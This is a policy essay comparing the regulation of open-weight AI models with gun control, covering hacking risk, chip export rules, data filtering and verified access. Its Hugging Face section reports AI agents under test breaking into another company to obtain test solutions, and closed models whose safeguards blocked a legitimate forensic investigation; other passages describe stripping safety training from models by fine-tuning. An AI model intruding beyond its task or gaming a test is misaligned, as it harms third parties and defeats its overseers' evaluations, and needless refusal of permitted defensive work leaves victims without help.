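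AI can help defenders find flaws sooner and draft patches faster. But attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it before most people have updated. AI does much less to speed up patching at a hospital, which may have to test the patch on its own equipment and then find a quiet night to restart the machines.

In the long run, software companies have an advantage that shopkeepers lack, since they can attack their own product before anyone else sees it. If a model can find nearly all the flaws that an attacker with a similar model could use, a careful company will fix them before selling the program. Software could then become much safer than it is now. But during the transition, the world would still be running decades of old code that nobody has checked this way, and that is when the "carnage" Wroe fears would occur.

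Wroe also rejects the claim that open-weight models are safer because millions of people can examine and improve them, as they do with open-source software. In Open Forum he objects that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse, not about bugs in the model. He compares releasing a powerful model to copying the brains of the last generation's best hackers and giving the copies loftier intentions. This is a fair reply to the claim about bugs in models, but a weaker one to people who want to use a model to find bugs in other systems, since a company might well want to hire one of those hackers to do that work.

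### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for anyone to download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out from beginning to end over a weekend, in many thousands of actions. The agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

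AI helped the defenders too. A monitoring system flagged the intrusion, using language models to distinguish real threats from routine activity. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attackers had done. The company says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one, but says its experience is not an argument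 against safeguards on closed models.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was testing their hacking ability without the usual safeguards. The models correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test, and evidently tried to get them.

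Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. They are right about the investigation, because a ban on open-weight models would have taken away the tool that the victim used to understand the attack. The ban would not have prevented the attack, which came from closed models inside a leading AI company.

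The incident is weaker evidence that wide access stops attacks. GLM-5.2 was first used after the intruders were inside, so it shortened the clean-up but did not keep them out. The case also does not test how open weights affect the number of attackers, because no malicious user was involved. Verified access for professional investigators would have solved the refusal problem, but they would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside company.

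Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with its own AI specialists and powerful computers. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same with a smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four desktop machines at a tolerable price. That may be true, but a dental practice that has just lost its patient records will not have four such machines or anyone who knows how to use the model.

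### How long the head start lasts

The attack showed what OpenAI's leading closed models could do in July 2026 with their safeguards off. By mid-August, AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and one of those models was Meta's, Chan and Ortutay report. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones, as Astral Codex Ten predicts, anyone could download a model with similar abilities in early 2027. Defenders with access to the strongest models have roughly until then to find and fix the vulnerabilities those models can exploit. A list of break-ins won't show whether they are succeeding, because an attack blocked by an earlier patch may leave no trace.

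If well-meaning users fail to stop malicious ones, Scott Alexander expects billions of dollars of damage but not the collapse of the internet, because governments would ban open-weight models before that happened. That is plausible, but a ban would come too late for the people already harmed.

### Biology has no automatic updates

Defenders can't send everyone a patch for a biological threat, as they can for a software flaw. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and researchers designed a vaccine within days. AI might have shortened the design work a little, but most of the delay came afterward. Regulators did not approve the first thoroughly tested vaccines until December, and manufacturers then needed many more months to produce billions of doses. Health workers had to vaccinate people one at a time, and some people refused.

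An attacker faces physical obstacles as well, and in the laboratory trial described earlier, AI did little to help beginners past them. But an attacker who succeeds in making a contagious virus needs only a small quantity, because it copies itself, while the defenders must protect nearly everybody. Giving the same model to ten million well-meaning people doesn't remove that imbalance, since very few of them can manufacture a vaccine.

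Some biological defences work before anyone knows what the attack will be. Better ventilation reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests. These measures resemble good security practice, and AI can help people plan them. But they take years of building work and regulation, so a six-month lead that might be enough to repair a web browser is nearly useless for refitting a country's schools and hospitals.

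Zuckerberg left biological threats out of his balance-of-power argument. Wroe replies in Open Forum that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for hacking either. That doesn't follow, because defenders can distribute a software patch as fast as an attack spreads, but they can't do that with a vaccine. Zuckerberg was right to make the exception, and his argument about hacking has to be judged on evidence about hacking.

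### When does wide access favour defenders?

Wide access is most likely to help defenders if they get a new ability before attackers do, if repairs reach most people quickly, and if the people who need protection can afford to use what is available.

Giving defenders a head start usually requires some restriction on access. If a developer releases a model to everyone on the same day, attackers can use it immediately, while defenders still have to write, test and install their patches. Delangue's demand that every defender have access is therefore easiest to accept some months after a model first appears. AI companies already give selected defenders early access to their strongest models, and the closed models' lead over open ones provides a further delay. The delay helps only those who use it to make repairs.

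The speed of repair varies widely. A large online service can patch its own servers in an afternoon, and most phones update themselves overnight, but a hospital scanner or a cheap home router may go for years without an update. A better supply of patches doesn't help these devices, and their owners may have to disconnect or replace them.

Resources are just as uneven, though defence doesn't require everyone to own a powerful model. A bakery's website is safe from a known flaw if the company that hosts it installs the patch. According to Chan and Ortutay, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future argues that people need shared access to open AI to protect against attacks on voting systems and benefits offices. The officials and contractors who run those systems do need capable tools, but a voter can't secure a voting machine with a chatbot.

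At the end of 2026, well-run organisations with up-to-date software probably meet these conditions reasonably well. Small organisations and those that depend on old equipment mostly don't, and there are many of them. Wide access to models with strong new hacking abilities would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders at first, even if it led to safer software in the end. Withdrawing older and weaker models would mainly hurt defenders who follow the rules, such as a company that needs to read through 17,000 events quickly, because attackers already have copies of the open ones.

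## Can a downloadable model be controlled as a gun can?

Gun bans usually do hinder criminals, although the slogan that only outlaws will have guns, or AI, implies that they don't. In a study published in 2007, when Chicago still banned handguns, Cook, Ludwig and two other researchers found that criminals there had real trouble buying one. Sellers were few, reliable information was scarce, and gangs mostly lent or rented their guns to their own members. Japan's strict gun law has kept shootings rare. They killed one person in 2021, in a country of about 125 million. But the law did not stop a man from assassinating the former prime minister, Shinzo Abe, with a home-made gun the following year.

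A ban can keep guns from most criminals, though not the most determined ones. It can do this only because guns are physical objects that somebody has to make, carry and hand over.

### An object and a file

A powerful AI model is easier to control than a gun before its release and much harder to control afterwards. Training a leading model takes far more money and skill than making a rifle, and few companies can do it. But once a model is trained, another copy costs almost nothing. A factory has to make each gun separately, so a government can cut off the supply by closing the factory.

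Gun law also relies on dealers being able to check buyers at the point of sale. A developer can check people who ask for a model's weights, but any one of those it approves can pass the file on to people it never checked. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

Police can use a serial number to trace a gun to its first buyer, because no two guns of the same make carry the same number. Copies of a model, however, are identical. Gomes discusses watermarks and other ways to link a piece of text to the model that produced it. An investigator could use these to identify the model a criminal used, but if a million people had downloaded it, the investigator would still have to find the criminal among them.

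When the police confiscate a gun, its owner no longer has it. If they confiscate a laptop with a model on it, the owner can download the model again, and so can everybody else. A stolen pistol is also gone from the household, whereas someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original in place. Only one person can fire a pistol at a time, but hundreds of people can use a single copy of a model at once if it runs on a large enough server.

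The most important difference may be in how modifications spread. Someone who wants to convert a hundred rifles has to alter each one, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the result for others to use without any skill. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models have a related weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can at least screen what customers send to that service, or shut it down.

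A downloadable model is less troublesome than a gun only in that it becomes less dangerous with age. A hacking model from 2023 is not much use against software that newer models have since searched for flaws, whereas a well-kept pistol from 1926 is as deadly as ever.

### Guns made at home

Home-made guns are the firearms most like downloadable models. Some people print parts from a design file, and others buy a kit. Buyers can turn some kits into a working gun within minutes using common hand tools, according to Langholz (2025), in *Garland v. VanDerStok*. The guns had no serial numbers, so people called them ghost guns.

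In 2022 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats such kits as firearms. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, anyone who sells a kit that a buyer can readily convert into a working gun must have a federal licence, run background checks, keep records of sales, and make sure that the guns have serial numbers.

Opponents sued, arguing that Congress had given the ATF power over firearms and that a box of parts is not a firearm. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in March 2025 by seven votes to two. The case was about the meaning of the Gun Control Act of 1968, not the Second Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion found that the act covers at least some kits,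 which was enough to uphold the rule. Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that sellers may still challenge the rule's application to a particular product. The rule might not cover a kit that takes special tools or real expertise to finish.

The evidence on whether the rule works is encouraging but limited. Federal figures show that police recovered fewer than 4,000 ghost guns in 2018 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. After the rule took effect, the numbers levelled off or fell in several large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore, according to papers filed in the case. Some states had passed their own laws by then, and violent crime was falling generally, so the federal rule can't explain the whole change. Some criminals may also have gone back to ordinary guns. Still, the figures suggest that such laws do affect criminals, many of whom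 had evidently been buying kits because they were easy to buy.

The legal idea behind the rule would transfer well to AI. The ATF judges a kit by what a buyer can readily make of it, rather than by its condition when sold. A regulator could likewise judge an open-weight model by what it can do once its safeguards are removed, since removing them takes so few resources. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way before releasing it, by training it for malicious tasks. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing anything comparable. European law currently comes closer to judging a model as released. Gomes observes that under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computing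 power to qualify.

The enforcement mechanism transfers less well, because the kit rule works through companies that sell kits. It doesn't cover a person who prints a gun from a file instead of buying a kit. To stop that, officials have to target the file or the printer, and Manhattan's district attorney has tried both. He persuaded an online library of 3D-printing designs to remove its gun files, and he asked a manufacturer to make printers that detect gun parts and block their printing.

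FOSS Force's *Dear Mr. District Attorney, Fight 3D Printed Guns the Right Way* (2025) argues that neither removing gun files nor making printers block gun parts can work, although its author supports gun control. He expects the removal of files to fail, as earlier efforts to remove pirated films and music did. Photocopiers can block the copying of banknotes, he writes, because there are only a few hundred designs and everyone knows exactly what they look like. A gun part can be almost any shape, so a printer that reliably blocked every possible part would also have to block a great many harmless objects. He would prefer tighter control of the materials needed to make guns at home.

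This argument rests on reasoning rather than a measurement of what the district attorney achieved, and it sets the standard too high. A library that removes its gun files may stop a curious sixteen-year-old, even though it will not stop a committed gunmaker. The argument about the printers is stronger. A general-purpose machine can't easily be made to detect what its owner is using it for, and the same is true of a computer that runs an AI model. Long before AI chatbots, the encryption fight and Defense Distributed's gun files had shown how hard it is to recall anything that people have already copied.

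### Chips and hosting sites

A large model is much easier to store than to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But to answer questions at a useful speed, the whole model has to be in the fast memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten of them. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so ten would cost about $72 an hour.

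That is too much for most hobbyists to pay for long, but a gang that extorts millions from hospitals could easily afford it. But the gang has to rent the chips from somebody, which restores something like a point of sale. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and look for signs of an attack, even when it did not make the model. A customer with stolen identity papers may get past the check, as some gun buyers do.

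Smaller models need less hardware, and some can run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Nobody needs to police that model. But abilities that need a data centre today tend to need much less hardware later. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware is therefore a good barrier to the newest abilities but becomes a poor one within about two years.

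Gomes would put the controls into the chips, which could keep a verifiable record of large training runs and limit the work that unverified users may do. This avoids some of the printer's difficulty, since a chip can measure how much computing somebody is doing without identifying its purpose. It also helps that very few companies make the most powerful chips. But Gomes acknowledges that the millions of chips already in use lack these features, and that a system that can inspect what people compute could easily be used for surveillance.

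Hosting sites are another place to intervene. Most people get open-weight models from a handful of sites, mainly Hugging Face. Removing a model from them would make it harder to find and riskier to trust, since a file from a stranger may contain malicious software. As with the printing library, this would deter casual users more than professional criminals. But unlike Chicago's gun buyers, someone looking for a banned model would need to find only one working link, and the supplier would lose nothing by sharing the model.

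Developers can also attach conditions to a model's licence, the contract that comes with the file. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several kinds, including bans on certain uses and a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue. Few of these terms have been tested in court. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. The outlaw slogan fits licence terms almost perfectly, because they restrain only people who care about keeping to them.

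### How far open models trail closed ones

The public cannot download the strongest closed models, but it can download equally capable ones once open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this delay. For each open-weight model, he counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the same index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

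| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The delay shows no steady trend across the releases, which run from 2024 to December 2026. It also lengthens between releases, because published weights stay the same as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. This partly explains why estimates differ. Mozilla put the average at about four months in September, and Scott Alexander's figure in August was six months.

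The delay is a poor guide to danger for two reasons. First, Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true delay is probably longer. Second, the index measures general ability, so a downloadable model can match a closed rival at writing and programming and still be well behind it at hacking or biology, particularly if its developer has tried to limit those abilities.

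### Chinese models and American chips

An American law about open-weight models would not reach the companies that make the best ones. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026, of which nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model in December was Ergo, which was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

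Smugglers have to get each gun past customs officers, and Australia's gun laws are easier to enforce because the country is surrounded by sea. But Moonshot can publish a model in Beijing, and people in Ohio can download it the same afternoon. The American government could forbid companies to host or use the model, and most would obey. Criminals already willing to break laws against hacking and fraud would not fear this one more. The government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, Mozilla reports.

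China has its own reasons to worry about what its companies release. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a rule would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at finding flaws. But the proposal is evidence against the common assumption that Beijing will allow any release that embarrasses the Americans.

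The United States has put most of its effort into controlling chips, which are physical objects. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop this.

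According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

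That threshold is far above the handful of chips needed to run a model, so the rule targets training new models and serving them to very many customers. It does not affect copies already in circulation. The same document formally abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The category had not covered published weights. In effect, the government gave up a general control on model weights while tightening controls on hardware, though it can still restrict particular models, as its June order to Anthropic shows.

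The pressure seems to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship. They attribute the delay partly to American companies' success in stopping distillation and say the chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

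A simple calculation leads to a similar answer. Suppose Moonshot were the only source of open-weight models and each new model were 64 days behind at release. The delay would average about five months if releases were six months apart, and about eight if they were a year apart. The chip rule might therefore give defenders about three more months, which would be useful but would not amount to disarmament.

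Even that much is uncertain. Z.AI released a smaller model in November and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Smugglers have also got some chips through. Gomes cites an American prosecution over a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Physical objects are still easier to control, because prosecutors could find the shipments and follow the false paperwork, which nobody can do with a download.

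### Can safety survive a download?

If nobody can recall a model, the developer has to make it safe before releasing it. Trained refusals don't last, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Researchers have therefore tried to remove specific knowledge from finished models (unlearning) and to build models that resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues report the usual criticisms, that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user, but think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

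Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this with text relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on filtered data, then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

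Moonshot applied the same idea to the hacking skills of a very large model. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the model's trial-and-error practice tasks, but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

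The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the gain in hacking ability apparently came with the gain in programming ability. This is to be expected, since finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding the program. Filtering is more promising for biology, where an attacker needs specialised facts that a model doesn't need in order to write excellent software.

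Moonshot was also limited in what it could filter. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the new model presumably retained anything about hacking that Kimi K3 had learned at the start. A developer who filtered the data from the beginning might do better, but would have to train a new model from scratch.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. By that standard the filtering worked, though narrowly. Moonshot scored a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 per cent on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score, and the filtered one did not. But an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead. The filtering also weakens Kimi by the same few points for people who want to find flaws and repair them,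 which matters because Moonshot itself recommends open-weight models for checking old software that gets little attention.

### Would only outlaws have AI?

The slogan is strongest against a law passed after a model's release. If Congress made it a crime to possess Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hospital's security team would delete its copy, but serious criminals such as ransomware gangs would keep theirs. The law could still shut down public services that sell the model's worst uses, such as making sexual images of a neighbour, to people with no technical skill. It could also stop cloud companies from running the model.

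Before release the slogan mostly fails, because criminals can't train a leading model. They depend on a developer to publish one, and developers are large companies with offices, investors and a lot to lose. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, every criminal with enough hardware could have them that week. Because it doesn't, they have to trick a service that can cut them off, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. This depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure, since a single theft would undo it.

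But a restriction before release has to cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Suppose Congress had banned American open-weight releases in November 2026. Amazon could not have published Ergo on 1 December, and honest American companies would have lost a model they could run themselves. Criminals would have lost very little, because Ergo scored 323 and a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been available for almost a month. People who say that only outlaws would benefit are close to right about that ban. It would matter to criminals only if American companies were about to publish a model better than the best Chinese one.

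The form of the law matters as well as its timing. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models even after release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that no developer of an open-weight model could have met these duties, because developers can't patch or police copies on other people's computers. A safety standard of this kind would in effect ban open-weight models. Developers could comply with a rule that required them to test a model once, before publication and with its safeguards removed.

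Even a well-timed restriction has a drawback, which the slogan gets backwards. It keeps the weights from everybody, including honest people, and leaves them with whatever access the developer chooses to sell. It also works only until another capable developer abroad publishes an equivalent model. In late 2026 that developer is probably in China, so Moonshot's decisions about what to filter, and Beijing's about what to let out, may affect what criminals can download more than any law Congress passes.

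## Which gun laws have a counterpart for AI, and do they work?

Most gun laws leave guns legal but make them slower to buy, harder for some people to get, or harder to steal. AI companies and lawmakers have tried a rough equivalent of each.

RAND's ratings of gun laws run from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive. A moderate rating requires at least two studies that support a conclusion and none that contradict it, according to The Trace (2020). The ratings express confidence that a law has some effect, and a law can earn a high rating for a small one. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports these ratings from the latest edition:

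| Gun law | Evidence that it reduces deaths | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks by dealers | Moderate (gun homicides) | Identity checks on users |
| Permits to purchase | Limited (gun homicides and all homicides) | Verified access |
| Waiting periods | Moderate (gun suicides and all homicides) | Staged release |
| Bans on high-capacity magazines | Limited (mass shootings) | Capability thresholds |
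| Safe-storage laws | Supportive (gun suicides, accidents and gun homicides among the young) | Protection of unreleased weights |

Nobody has comparable evidence for the AI measures. A company can count the dangerous requests it blocked, but that doesn't show how much harm it prevented, just as a count of the sales that gun dealers refused doesn't show how many crimes the refusals prevented.

The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* objects that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy the foundation considers left-wing, has paid for RAND's gun research since 2018. But the foundation also says that RAND paid for the earlier work itself, and that the first edition, from 2018, was just as anti-gun as the fifth. The change of funder therefore can't explain much of the alleged bias.

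Daniel Webster, a gun-policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, makes a more useful criticism in The Trace: RAND groups together laws that differ in important ways. The same could happen with "verified access" to AI, which might mean anything from asking for a credit card number to government vetting.

### Permits and verified access

At an American gun shop, the buyer fills in a form and the dealer runs a federal background check, which usually takes minutes. Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer must first apply for a permit from the police or another authority, often in person and with fingerprints. Dealers and private sellers may sell only to permit holders.

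Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated that the law had cut gun homicides by 40 per cent over its first ten years, compared with a weighted average of other states. Rhode Island made up most of that average, so an unusual run of killings there could have exaggerated the result. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated a 28 per cent reduction.

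Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. An early study estimated that this raised gun homicides by about 25 per cent, and McCourt and colleagues, using more years of data, estimated 47 per cent. The extra years include a surge of killings in St Louis that followed the 2014 unrest in nearby Ferguson and may have had causes other than the repeal.

Gun deaths fell in a state that adopted permits and rose in one that dropped them, which is some evidence that permits work, though two states are a small sample. RAND is more confident than it used to be that permits reduce homicides, but still rates the evidence only "limited". County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence strong, but relies partly on the lower rates of gun death in states with permits. That comparison is weak support because those states differ from others in many ways.

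McCourt and colleagues found no clear benefit from background checks on private sales in states that didn't also require permits, but RAND sees moderate evidence that such checks reduce homicides. If permits do work better, one reason may be that people buying guns for criminals are less willing to lie to the police than to a shopkeeper. Similarly, an AI company that only asks users to tick a box saying they are security researchers has probably achieved very little.

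Verified access is usually much stricter than that. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations that would use it to secure software. By late June the government was helping to choose who could use such models. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic could restore its newer model, Mythos 5, only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for a time, at the administration's request.

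Federal law lets an adult buy a gun unless something in their record disqualifies them. Verified access starts from the opposite presumption, since applicants must show a good reason to use the model. In *Bruen*, the Supreme Court struck down a similar New York rule that required people to show a special need before they could carry a handgun. A private company may choose its customers this way, but a government that required companies to do so would treat AI users more strictly than it treats most gun owners.

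AI companies also have no equivalent of the federal database that gun dealers consult. If one company bans a user, another may not know. A list of people convicted of computer crimes would miss first offenders and most foreign hackers.

Verified access has a large advantage over a gun permit because the provider of a closed model can watch what a customer does with it and cut off access in seconds. The provider loses this control once people can download the model. Officials rarely learn what a permit holder does with a gun, and when someone loses the right to own one, the police may have to go and collect it. Napoletano reports stronger evidence for banning gun possession by people under domestic-violence orders when another law makes them surrender their guns.

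### Waiting periods and refusals

A waiting period delays every buyer for a few days, in the hope that a suicidal crisis or fit of rage will pass. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that such laws reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by about 6 per cent. The Verge Today's *When gun buyers have to wait for their guns, fewer people die* (2017) reports their conclusion that existing waiting periods were preventing about 750 deaths a year, and that extending them nationwide could prevent another 910.

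Part of their evidence came from the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on handgun buyers from 1994 to 1998 in states without similar rules. The act introduced background checks at the same time, which makes the effect of the wait hard to isolate. In 2000, Ludwig and Cook found no clear fall in homicide under the same law, only fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over.

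The evidence on suicide is more consistent. Arnold and Priestley (2025), summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by about 2 per cent. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by nearly 3 per cent if nobody switched to another method. The actual fall of about 2 per cent suggests that most people deterred from gun suicide did not switch. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports that waiting periods are associated with a 13 per cent lower rate of gun suicide.

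*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) also found a fairly large fall in gun suicides, 12 per cent, and no sign that people turned to other methods. But it reports a fall of 37 per cent among white people, who account for the great majority of American gun suicides. That is hard to reconcile with 12 per cent overall, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

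In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, Miessler (2026), who writes about security and technology, applies the same reasoning to AI. He notes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but shops don't sell them beside the groceries because we want some friction between a bad impulse and the act. He wants popular chatbots to decline and offer to talk when someone asks for help with hurting themselves or another person. He accepts that other models will give the help, but he doesn't want those to be the ones billions of people use.

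This is an argument for safe defaults, and it applies to open-weight models too. If a downloaded model still has its trained refusals, they obstruct an impulsive user, though a determined one can remove them. Miessler himself wants everyone to have open models at least as good as the closed ones.

A model's safeguards are probably a weaker obstacle than a waiting period. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, presumably because people in closer counties could drive across the border. No one has to travel to reach a model without safeguards online, though a person in distress may not know where to look or may not bother.

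Friction is also much less effective against planned attacks. Suppose 900 people would act on impulse and do 1 unit of harm each, while 100 determined people would do 100 units each. If refusals deter half the first group and none of the second, they prevent 450 of the 1,000 harmful acts but only about 4 per cent of the total harm. Refusing would still be well worth doing, particularly if many of the 450 would have hurt themselves.

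The Trace (2024) reports that RAND has given its top rating to the evidence that minimum ages for buying guns reduce gun suicides among young people. The obvious AI counterpart is an age check on chatbots, which a company can run on its own service but not on someone else's copy of a model.

### Staged release

Staged release of an AI model also involves waiting, but the delay gives other people time to test the model and prepare, whereas a gun waiting period gives the buyer time to calm down. In 2019 OpenAI published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months while it looked for misuse. In 2026 the restricted release of Mythos Preview came about two months before the public release of Fable 5, which had similar abilities but stronger safeguards.

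A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, ABC News reports. A month is long enough to find many problems in a model, but too short for a hospital that takes six months to install security updates.

A developer can release an open-weight model in stages, first offering it as a closed service, where the developer can see how people misuse it. Only the last stage, publishing the weights, is irreversible.

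### Machine guns and capability thresholds

Federal law restricts machine guns because of what they can do, no matter how trustworthy the buyer is. It bans the sale of new ones to civilians, and a civilian who wants an older, registered one must submit fingerprints and a photograph, pay a $200 tax and wait for federal approval. Murderers hardly ever use these registered guns. But the rules are national, so researchers can't compare states with and without them. The ban has also pushed prices into the tens of thousands of dollars, which may deter criminals as much as the paperwork does.

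Bans on high-capacity magazines are easier to study because they differ from state to state. They also limit a weapon's capability by making a shooter reload more often. RAND finds limited evidence that the bans reduce the number or deadliness of mass shootings. Napoletano points out that such shootings are too rare for researchers to detect a law's effects easily. This problem is worse for AI capability thresholds, because the disasters they are meant to prevent may never have happened.

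A dangerous model is also much harder to define than a machine gun. An examiner can tell whether a gun fires more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test of a particular ability, such as breaking into a network, but the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. American law has a similar rule for guns, which requires owners to register rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. Both the number of calculations and the length of a barrel are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

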